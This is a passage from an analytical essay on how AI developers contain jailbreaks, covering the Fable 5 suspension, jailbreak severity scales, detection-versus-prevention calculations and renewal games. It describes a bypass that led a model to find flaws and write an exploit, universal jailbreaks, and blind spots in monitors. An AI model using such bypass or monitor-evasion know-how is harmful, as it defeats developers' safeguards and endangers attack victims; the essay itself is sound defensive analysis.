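Computer security teams often plan as if an intruder were already inside, an approach called "assume breach". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, written when the order led the company to withdraw the model, takes a similar view of jailbreaks. It argues that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to them, and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and relies on monitoring to catch and stop the ones that succeed.

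Better prevention usually makes containment less valuable, but prevention that slows attackers down can make it more valuable. Suppose an attacker needs fifty answers and the developer takes ten days to respond to a breach. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker could get all fifty in an afternoon, before the developer responds. If each answer requires a new jailbreak that takes a day to find, the project takes fifty days, and the developer can stop four-fifths of it.

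The opposing view is that developers have to stop catastrophic information before it gets out. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, rapid response, may be inadequate alone where a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. Clymer and colleagues likewise leave fast-moving threats as an open problem, because a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time. Developers can still try to reduce the damage outside the AI system, for example by warning the authorities or strengthening the systems an attacker might target. Clymer and colleagues point out that such measures can make an attempt less likely to succeed and less harmful if it does.

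Assuming breach is clearly the better plan for fraud and long hacking campaigns, because most of the harm comes after the first success and there is plenty of activity to monitor. It doesn't help with stolen weights. Biology is the hard case, and the disagreement there depends on whether a dangerous project needs one crucial answer or months of help. The bird flu researcher's thousands of messages suggest that real projects can involve long use of a model. But that researcher was a working scientist who got mostly clerical help from Anthropic's weakest models, and a stronger model might have supplied the important part in a single session.

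Suppose half the expected harm from biological misuse comes from long projects, and the developer would stop 80% of them in time. Containment would then prevent 40% of the harm, which is worthwhile, but even a faster response couldn't prevent more than 50%. Since nobody knows the real proportion, and a mistake could kill many people, a developer should plan its biology safeguards as if most of the harm came from answers it can't take back.

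But stronger blocking also has limits. Two of the cases in Anthropic's report involved research on venoms and toxins. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because the same work could lead to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access, in which users are vetted first. Vetting keeps out most dangerous users, and if one gets through by lying, the developer knows whom to contact.

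## How serious must a breach be before access is withdrawn?

A developer that learns of twenty new jailbreaks in a week can't spend ten days investigating each of them, so it needs to triage them. Triage also determines how drastic the response should be. Closing an account affects one user, while retraining a classifier affects everyone whose harmless requests resemble the jailbreak. Withdrawing the model stops everyone who was misusing it but also takes it away from all its legitimate users, so it is usually the most disruptive form of containment.

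Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after releasing it in June 2026 because of a jailbreak it considered minor. The US government disagreed, and at the time there was no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took its report to administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

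On Friday 12 June, according to an official whom Axios doesn't name, the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An unnamed source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m., ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

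The vetted defenders who used Mythos 5 also lost access, but they were the first to get it back. On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes these organisations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

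By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers it lets through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic's announcement has no figure for the extra false refusals the classifier causes in routine coding and debugging, so outsiders can't tell whether the added protection justifies them.

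The 99% figure is also Anthropic's own. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats it as independently verified by CAISI, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A high score against one technique also doesn't guarantee much protection against its variants. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, repaired defences did somewhat worse against unseen versions of an attack.

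### What the bypass showed

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow. The company understood that it essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws Anthropic had seen the model find were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer would be able to release a new model if a finding like this justified recalling one that hundreds of millions of people could use.

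Anthropic later tested the findings on weaker models and reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

That conclusion fits the vulnerability finding better than it fits the exploit. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk cybersecurity uses it means to block, and it blocks automated exploit writing because attackers can build on known flaws. The safeguards therefore failed to block something they were meant to block, even if the result gave attackers nothing new.

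The government's reasons are harder to assess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government didn't publish the order, although the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* says a US official confirmed it. The public knows the reasoning mainly from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. An administration official said that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass Mythos's level. The official said models at or above that level would have to go through the administration so it could make sure the national security apparatus was ready for them. Another source faulted Anthropic's attitude, saying the company had dismissed the report as isolated when it should have repaired the safeguard or paused access.

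Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had unlocked. The officials' arguments suggest that they judged it by what the model could do if its safeguards failed more badly, and that they took the report as a sign that this might happen. In their view, it matters little that a weaker model can produce the same output, because no jailbreak of a weaker model can lead to Mythos-level attacks.

Anthropic's tests don't fully resolve this concern. They show that other models can reproduce the examples in Amazon's report, but the same prompts might get results from Fable 5 on harder code where a weaker model would fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. To check this claim, an outsider would have to try the technique on difficult targets and compare the best results from each model.

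Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research, because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), she adds that developers can't remove this ability without making a model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic gave her the report, though she says it isn't paying her. Her argument is a strong reason not to treat the vulnerability finding as an attack, but it doesn't establish how likely a worse jailbreak was. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI later failed to find a universal jailbreak, which is some evidence that the safeguards were strong, although FAR.AI tested the repaired version.

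### When withdrawal is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how both sides could have been reasonable. Suppose users would lose 10 units of benefit for each day without the model, after allowing for the older models they can use instead. If the jailbreak opens the model's most dangerous capabilities, attackers will do 500 units of extra harm a day. With a probability p that it does, withdrawing the model is better than leaving it alone when

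p × 500 > 10, or equivalently p > 2%

Someone who puts p at 5% should withdraw the model, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should not. If harm and lost benefit both build up at a steady rate, repair time doesn't affect the threshold, because a longer repair increases both in proportion. It does affect how much is lost if the developer decides wrongly.

Evidence can change p quickly, which is a reason to pause access briefly when a report looks alarming and testing will take only a day or two. Access should return once the tests have lowered p below the threshold. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was sound, the case for keeping Fable 5 offline was much weaker after the comparison was complete, however strong it was on the first night.

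The calculation changes more if the developer can withdraw only part of the model. Suppose it can send all cybersecurity requests to an older model, which prevents 90% of the extra harm but takes 2 units a day from users. This is better than doing nothing when p is above about 0.4%. Full withdrawal takes another 8 units a day from users and prevents only the last 50 units of harm, so it becomes the best choice only when p is above 16%, up from 2% without the partial option.

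Anthropic already had the basis for such a measure, because Fable 5 could fall back to an older model and initially blocked biology queries. It isn't clear whether a similar block on cybersecurity would have satisfied the government, since the order was about who could use the model, and Anthropic had no quick way to separate users by nationality. A developer that wants to avoid shutting everyone out therefore has to build partial measures in advance, including switches for particular subjects, a fallback model and reliable checks on who its users are.

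Withdrawal may also affect how other companies behave. Someone familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to a licensing regime in practice, because companies would not want to cross the White House. This concern might make developers more careful before a release, but it might also make them less willing to disclose a minor jailbreak if they think the government could shut down the model in response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that researchers already lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix the ones they learn of.

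### Rating a jailbreak

A common scale for rating jailbreaks would help developers and officials discuss them more usefully. Without one, they may not agree on what counts as a jailbreak. When an AI researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post showed no jailbreak of its safety systems. The researcher had got the model past its own refusals, but the separate classifiers still worked. With a common scale, Anthropic could have called this a jailbreak of one layer and given it a low rating.

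In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak gets points on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on;
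- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The total points determine a provisional level, but if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one good answer out of ten still needs expertise. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, or if no repair is possible soon.

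The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's proposal but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had shaped it. The framework scores four components from 0 to 3 and combines them into a rating from low to critical: capability gain and capability scope, which measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which measure likelihood. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

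The table applies the Forum's components to two invented jailbreaks. The narrow one makes a model find a known flaw in one program. The universal one makes it do nearly anything its cybersecurity safeguards should prevent.

| Component | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: free models find the same flaw | 3: the model performs as if it had no safeguards |
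| Capability scope | 0: it works only on that program | 3: it works unchanged for finding flaws and for writing malware |
| Ease of deployment | 3: a novice pastes in one prompt and the model does the rest | 3: the same |
| Ease of discovery | 3: anyone can look it up | 0: finding it took an enormous computing budget |
| Sum | 6 | 9 |

The two jailbreaks differ more in severity than in total score. Tom's Hardware explains that capability gain acts as a floor and a ceiling for the other factors, so the narrow jailbreak can't earn a serious rating by being easy to find and use. The universal jailbreak is serious even while only its discoverers know it. If they publish it, its discovery score rises from 0 to 3 and its total from 9 to 12, possibly within an hour. The developer should therefore begin the repair while the technique is still secret, and have a partial withdrawal of access ready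 in case it leaks.

Whatever rating a breach receives, the developer still has to compare the harm with what users would lose, as in the calculation above, before deciding whether to withdraw the model. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum's scores are meant to help organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

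### What software security learned from its own scores

Both scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, warns that organisations came to rely too heavily on CVSS. For years, the US government set repair deadlines by CVSS score, although the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. Research cited in the newsletter found that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The government has since replaced those rules with a method that considers such factors. Another system, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, can reportedly achieve the same reduction in risk with an eighth of the repair work.

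Jailbreak ratings could go wrong in the same way. Ease of use and discovery indicate how likely misuse is, but not whether it is happening. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for misuse by searching its records for the technique. If two jailbreaks have the same rating and one appears in the accounts of a known criminal group, the developer should deal with that one first.

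The rating also leaves out what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems, where the same jailbreak could do far more damage. Kumari reports that Microsoft also thinks severity should depend on consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not on the technique alone. Developers often don't know how their customers have connected a model, so customers would need to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, just as most didn't with CVSS.

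Its other concern is that the companies being rated control the scales. It favours an independent body to maintain them, such as the security organisation OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the concern is sound. Anthropic proposed its scale after a damaging dispute, and Amazon's finding would score 0 on it if Anthropic's own tests are right. Since a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, someone other than the developer should repeat those tests before anyone relies on them.

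### Severity when other models catch up

Both scales measure a jailbreak against the tools that attackers already have, so its severity can fall without any change in the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, because in the example no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

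This comparison is right for deciding whether to withdraw one model, because attackers can switch to another, but it is a poor measure of how much danger people are in. Suppose that in January only one model can help with a type of attack on hospitals, and its jailbreak leads to 1,000 units of harm a year. By July, a free model gives the same help, more criminals use it, and these attacks cause 3,000 units of harm a year. The jailbreak's capability gain has fallen from 3 to 0, even though the harm to hospitals has tripled.

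Developers can also use one another's weaknesses as an excuse. If five companies' models share a weakness, each company can truthfully say that the other four models offer the same help, so all five jailbreaks score 0. Yet repairing all five models could prevent most of the harm, even though repairing any one would prevent almost none of it. The problem gets worse if the available tools include competitors' models that are easy to jailbreak. In Tom's Hardware's example of an attack that floods a website with traffic, a jailbreak is less serious because attackers have alternatives such as black-market services and models with fewer safeguards.

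The Forum partly anticipates this objection, stressing that a jailbreak with a score of 0 isn't necessarily harmless and that companies should still handle it under their usual policies and cybersecurity ratings. But a team with more jailbreaks than it can repair will probably leave those scored 0 until last, and may never reach them. To prevent that, developers could keep two ratings. The relative rating would guide emergency action on a single model, including withdrawal. An absolute rating, based on the damage an attack could do regardless of where the help came from, would guide common minimum standards and help hospitals and software suppliers judge how urgently to strengthen their own defences.

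## How do unnoticed breaches change the division of effort?

A developer can rate a jailbreak, close an account or withdraw a model only after noticing that something has gone wrong. A silent breach continues until the attacker finishes, loses interest or runs into some unrelated change. The average harm from a breach therefore depends on how many breaches the developer notices:

Harm per breach = q × harm until containment + (1 − q) × harm until the breach ends by itself

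The detection probability, q, is the chance that the developer notices a given breach. In an invented example, each breach does one unit of harm a day. The developer notices 90% of breaches (q = 0.9) and contains them in 2 days, while unnoticed breaches last 200 days. The expected harm per breach is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 21.8 units, and unnoticed breaches account for 20 of them.

The table shows the effect of various improvements. Halving the number of breaches leaves the harm from each one unchanged but halves the total harm, so it counts as 10.9.

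| Improvement | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8 |
| Contain detected breaches in 1 day instead of 2 | 20.9 |
| Contain detected breaches instantly | 20.0 |
| Notice 95% of breaches instead of 90% | 11.9 |
| Halve the number of breaches | 10.9 |

Responding faster helps little until the developer notices nearly all breaches. At the current detection rate, even an instant response would remove only 8% of the harm, and noticing one more breach in every 220 would help as much as halving the response time. If the developer noticed 99% of breaches, the unnoticed ones would do about as much total harm as the noticed ones, so halving the response time would remove a quarter of the harm. The developer should therefore improve detection first and response time later.

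It could easily do the opposite, because it can only measure response time. In the example, breaches last a median of 2 days but an average of 21.8. A manager who tracks the typical response time would conclude that the security team is excellent and miss more than nine-tenths of the harm.

Intrusions into company networks follow a similar pattern. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The median intrusion went undiscovered for 14 days. For espionage the median was 122 days, and cases involving a hidden program called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days. These attackers were inside their victims' own systems and weren't necessarily misusing an AI model, so these numbers don't give a value of q for an AI developer. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet, so the real delays may be longer.

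### Where the effort should go instead

When breaches can go unnoticed, detection, prevention, and limits that work without detection all become more valuable. The best mix of these depends on the kind of harm.

Detection suits harm that takes many steps, such as a long hacking campaign, because each step is another chance to notice it. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which replaces its data retention rule for business customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system looks for misuse spread over many requests.

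Attempts to hide can also reveal misuse. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported region who reached Claude through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the researchers it blocked meant harm, but it closed their accounts because they combined sensitive research with concealment. Someone who lives in a supported country and pays with their own card doesn't provide this clue.

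Developers probably get less outside help detecting breaches than other companies. In Mandiant's investigations, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and attackers told them in 14%. In ransomware cases, attackers told the victim 44% of the time because they wanted to be paid. Someone misusing a model gains nothing by telling the developer, and the victim of a scam or an intrusion may not know a model was involved.

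Prevention suits harm that is fast or hard to recognise. In biology, for example, one request from a dangerous project can look just like ordinary research. Business Today's *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research* explains that the safeguards on older Claude models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known bioweapons. The newest models have broader biology blocks, which work even when Anthropic would never have recognised the project behind a question.

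Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models. Stronger prevention may explain this, but Fable 5 was available for only the last part of the period the report covers, and misuse of it may have gone unnoticed.

Prevention helps less if it stops only breaches that the developer would have noticed anyway. Halving the number of breaches reduces the expected harm from 21.8 to 10.9 only if silent breaches also fall by half. If a new classifier stops half of all breaches but no silent ones, the harm falls only to 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 20.8. This could well happen, because Karne found that monitors mostly catch the requests that a model already refuses. Developers testing a new preventive layer should therefore separately count the attacks that their monitors miss.

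Limits that work without detecting breaches are best suited to harm that depends on volume or on who the user is. If a usage cap cut the daily harm of every breach to a fifth, the expected harm would fall from 21.8 to about 4.4, even if the developer never learned which accounts were dangerous. The cap could hold back a scam that needs thousands of conversations, or a laboratory collecting answers to train its own model, but it would not stop the grant application that took an hour. An attacker could also get around the cap by opening five accounts, so the developer would need identity checks that make extra accounts hard to get.

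Trusted access works better for dangerous research, where the risk comes from a few answers rather than thousands, because it doesn't depend on spotting a suspicious pattern. A vetted user can still misuse the model unnoticed, which is a reason to repeat the vetting from time to time.

Like vetting, a cap burdens legitimate users, such as a company with a large but innocent project. When detection works, the developer can act against one account and leave the others alone.

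### A game in which nobody sees the attack

Computer scientists have studied how often to renew a defence when nobody can see whether it has failed. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game between an attacker and a defender competing for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can move at any time for a penalty, and whoever moved last is in control. For the defender, a move might mean resetting the password or reinstalling the server's software. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player can find out who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is their share of time in control minus their average penalty over time.

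A takeover in this game doesn't set off an alarm, so the defender can't wait for one before moving. It has to move on a schedule, even though some moves will be wasted on a resource it already controls.

In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals, starting at random times. Suppose the attacker takes over every 200 days and the defender renews every 30. On average, a takeover comes halfway between two renewals, so the attacker keeps control for 15 days out of every 200, or 7.5% of the time.

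Renewing more often reduces this share but costs more. If a renewal costs the defender as much as one day of attacker control, the best interval is 20 days. The attacker then has control 5% of the time, and renewals cost the equivalent of another 5%. Renewing every 5 days or every 80 days would both cost about 21% in total. In general, as long as the defender moves at least as often as the attacker,

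Best interval = √(2 × cost of a renewal × time between takeovers)

If each renewal takes four times as much effort, the defender should renew half as often. If renewals take little effort, the defender can renew often and lose very little control. This is why van Dijk and colleagues advise designing systems that are easy to renew, such as servers that staff can quickly restore from a clean copy.

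A fixed schedule fails against an attacker who can tell when the defender last acted. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues give the example of companies that make employees change their passwords every 90 days. A thief notices the change when the stolen password stops working and can steal the new one immediately, but the employee doesn't learn of the theft by changing the password. The thief can then control the account almost all the time, so Bowers and colleagues recommend changing passwords at random intervals. AI developers have the same disadvantage, because an attacker sees at once when an update stops a jailbreak, while the developer may not know the jailbreak existed. Developers should therefore avoid updating their safeguards on predictable dates.

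Frequent renewal can also make an attack unprofitable. In another of Bowers and colleagues' examples, a thief can steal a company's 10,000 digital keys for $10,000 and earn $4 a year from each. The thief needs three months of access to earn back the $10,000, so the company can make the theft unprofitable by replacing the keys slightly more often than that. Each replacement costs $1 per key, or about $4 per key a year. If the thief can't tell when the company replaces the keys, a theft will on average come halfway between replacements, so replacing them every six months is enough.

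Detecting theft can let a company replace its keys less often. If each stolen key gives the company a one in 10,000 chance of discovering the theft, and discovery would make the keys worthless, the company can wait 248 days between replacements even when the thief can see each replacement. But this reasoning applies only to attackers who want a profit, since someone planning a terrorist attack might accept the loss.

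### Renewing an AI model's safeguards

An AI developer can renew its safeguards by retraining classifiers on the latest jailbreaks, replacing customers' API keys, or repeating identity checks and vetting. Suppose it does this every 30 days, and each renewal has a 50% chance of closing any given silent breach. A breach lasts 15 days on average before the first renewal. It takes two renewals on average to close it, which adds another 30 days. The mean life of a silent breach falls from 200 days to about 45, and the expected harm falls to

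0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 45 = 6.3 units

This is better than halving the number of breaches, and it doesn't require the developer to notice any more of them. The result depends heavily on how well the renewals work. If each renewal closed only a tenth of the remaining silent breaches, those breaches would last about 144 days on average and the expected harm would be about 16.

It also depends on each renewal having an independent chance of success, which is where the comparison with FlipIt is weakest. In the basic game, a move always restores control. But retraining a classifier may not stop a jailbreak, especially one the developer doesn't know about and so can't add to the training data. If one round of retraining misses a jailbreak for this reason, the next probably will too.

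Suppose renewal always closes half of the silent breaches and never closes the other half. The success rate at the first renewal is still 50%, but the mean life is now (15 + 200)/2, or about 108 days. The expected harm doubles to about 12.6 units. More frequent renewal would help little, because most of the remaining harm comes from breaches that it can't close.

van Dijk and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a variant of their game. Installing an update won't remove an attacker who used a flaw that nobody else knew about, but reinstalling all the software will, at a higher cost. Real attackers can survive thorough clean-ups too. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that BRICKSTORM routinely survived restarts and standard attempts to remove it.

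A developer should therefore combine different kinds of renewal. Replacing API keys cuts off a thief even if nobody knows about the theft. If keys had expired weekly, the group that used a stolen one for roughly three weeks would have lost access within seven days, although it might have stolen the replacement. Vetting users again could catch someone who has left the laboratory that qualified them for access. Neither measure stops a jailbreak, and doing so may require a classifier trained on different data or built differently.

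The comparison fails in other ways too. In *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to attacks that involve insiders, nobody can control only part of the resource. But a jailbroken model serves criminals and ordinary customers at the same time, and many attackers can use the same jailbreak. Closing that jailbreak could therefore stop several unnoticed breaches at once, while closing an account stops only one. Van Dijk and colleagues also designed their game for attackers who want lasting control, whereas an attacker who already has the answer they wanted loses nothing when the developer renews its safeguards.

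### Checking before renewing

Some renewals take a lot of resources, so it may be worth checking for a breach first. In *Are We Compromised?*, Pham and Cid add this option to FlipIt. The defender spends resources on a check at regular intervals and renews only if the check finds that the attacker has control.

If checks are always accurate, checking first is better than renewing without a check whenever a check costs at most a quarter as much as a renewal. If a check costs as much as a renewal or more, the defender should renew without checking. At costs in between, checking is better only if attacks are rare enough, because when attacks are frequent, most checks lead to a renewal anyway.

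Checks that miss some breaches have to cost less to be worthwhile. Pham and Cid prove that a check that finds 80% of breaches is at least as good as blind renewal if it costs no more than a fifth as much and attacks are frequent enough. If a renewal costs as much as 10 days of attacker control, "frequent enough" means at least one successful attack every 80 days. When attacks are rarer, blind renewal may be better, because it removes attackers that the check would keep missing. The proof assumes that there are no false alarms and that a breach the check has missed stays hidden until the attacker acts again.

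An AI developer could carry out one such check by running a newly trained classifier over old conversations. The new classifier might find misuse that the previous one missed, and those conversations would show which jailbreak the attacker used. The developer could then fix the weakness it exploited instead of hoping that routine retraining does so.

The check can cover only the conversations still on record. With 30 days of records, that is at most 15% of a 200-day breach. Mandiant warns that even 90 days of records is too short for long intrusions, because investigators can't find out how the attacker got in or prove how much was taken.

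### The costs of watching, and harm that comes too soon

The main objection to putting more effort into detection is that it exposes innocent people to more surveillance and false alarms. Suppose criminals are misusing 100 of a developer's million accounts. A monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1,000 innocent accounts. The developer could make the monitor sensitive enough to catch 95, but it would then flag 5,000 innocent accounts, which is 800 more false alarms for each extra misused account it catches.

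In the running example, detecting a breach that would otherwise go unnoticed prevents 198 units of harm. The more sensitive monitor is therefore worthwhile only if a false alarm causes less than about a quarter of a unit of harm. An automated second check that nobody reads probably meets that condition. Closing a hospital's account or having a stranger read a lawyer's confidential files might not. A developer can reduce the harm from false alarms by checking further before it takes away anyone's access.

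This objection is a good reason to limit monitoring, but it doesn't justify ignoring silent breaches. Usage caps and regular key replacement don't require anyone to read conversations, so a developer can still use them when more monitoring would invade too much privacy. Identity checks and trusted access protect privacy less well because they require personal documents.

Another objection is that some harm happens too quickly for even perfect detection to prevent it. Suppose each breach does 100 units of harm immediately and then one unit a day as before. The expected harm per breach is then 121.8 units. Raising the detection probability from 90% to 95% reduces this by 8%, and the monthly renewals in the first example reduce it by 13%. Halving the number of breaches still reduces total expected harm by 50%. The larger the share of harm that comes at the start, the more the developer should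 put into prevention, however many breaches go unnoticed.

Attackers can also pass on what they have gained before anyone responds. Criminals who specialise in breaking into networks often hand their access to another group, and Mandiant found that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak could post it online almost as quickly. Closing their account would then do little to stop others using it, although the developer could still repair the safeguard.

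## How can a developer estimate the breaches it has not seen?

A developer can count the breaches it has noticed, but the count doesn't show what share of breaches it detects. An empty incident log may mean that nobody got past the safeguards, or that the monitor is poor. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a breach happened this month, and its monitor flags nothing. If the monitor catches 80% of breaches, the chance of a breach falls to 0.1/0.6, or 17%. If it catches only 20%, the chance falls only to 0.4/0.9, or 44%.

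The result also depends on the starting estimate. A developer that started at 90%, perhaps because testers have broken every model it has released, would still be at 64% after a month in which the better monitor detected nothing.

Waiting longer helps only if the monitor gets a fresh chance to catch the breach each time. If a breach continues for ten months and the weaker monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching it each month, ten quiet months reduce a 50% chance of a breach to about 10%. But if the monitor misses the breach for a lasting reason, such as a language it can't read, ten quiet months are no more informative than one. The developer therefore needs evidence from outside its incident log. It can get this in four ways, each depending on an assumption that may be false.

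### Attacks that all fail

When a test has produced no successes, statisticians often use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the success rate could still be. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 random attacks without a success, a developer can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of such attacks succeed.

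If 1,000 test attacks all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%. But an attacker can also try 1,000 attacks, and if 0.1% of them succeed, which is well within the bound, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the developer would have to run 30,000 attacks without a success. The developer also has to recognise successes. If its grader misses a quarter of them, the bound from 1,000 attacks rises from 0.3% to 0.4%.

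The rule assumes that the attacks are a random sample of the ones the developer is worried about. FAR.AI's 1,000 failed random attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol put a bound on the success rate of random combinations of known techniques, but not on that of techniques missing from its collection or combinations an expert would choose. On the two models that FAR.AI broke, the expert's combinations did far better than random ones.

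A developer can apply the same rule to its traffic. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen requests that the monitor let through and find no misuse. Then at most about 0.3% of such requests are misuse, but on a service with a billion requests a day, that could still be three million. Reading a random sample can rule out widespread misuse but is nearly useless for finding a few dangerous users. It works better on a smaller group. If 100,000 of the day's requests concern virology and reviewers find no misuse in a random 1,000 of them, at most about 300 are harmful.

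### Overlap between two teams

A developer can estimate how many flaws it has missed by having two red teams search the same safeguards separately. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws. If its 10 flaws are also a third of all the flaws, the total is 30. The teams found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain unseen.

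The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If both teams had found 3 of the same flaws, the estimated total would be 40, with 21 unseen; if they had found 5 of the same flaws, it would be 24, with 7 unseen.

A larger problem is that the method assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 60 flaws, and each team has a 50% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 40 hard ones. Each team will find about 12 flaws, mostly easy ones, and about 5 will be on both lists. The estimate is then about 28 flaws, fewer than half the real number. If the teams start from the same published attacks, the estimate will be even lower, because their lists will overlap more for a reason unrelated to how many flaws exist. If they divide the subjects between them, the estimate will be too high, because they will rarely find the same flaw. When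 the teams search the same subjects, the developer should treat the result as a minimum.

The developer can also apply this method to breaches by comparing the misused accounts its monitor caught with the ones outsiders reported, as long as the outsiders didn't learn of them from the developer.

In computer security, people who search separately for flaws may find few of the same ones. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed a private collection of more than 200 software exploits and the undisclosed flaws they relied on, gathered between 2002 and 2016. They found that in a year, other people discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile of flaws. If jailbreaks are similar, a red team whose findings rarely match those of outsiders should conclude that many more flaws exist, rather than that it is far ahead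 of everyone else.

The true overlap between searchers could differ from 5.7%. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study's collection of flaws is small and may not be typical. It also notes that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of keeping flaws secret mostly worry about adversaries finding the same ones and keeping them secret too.

### Planted breaches

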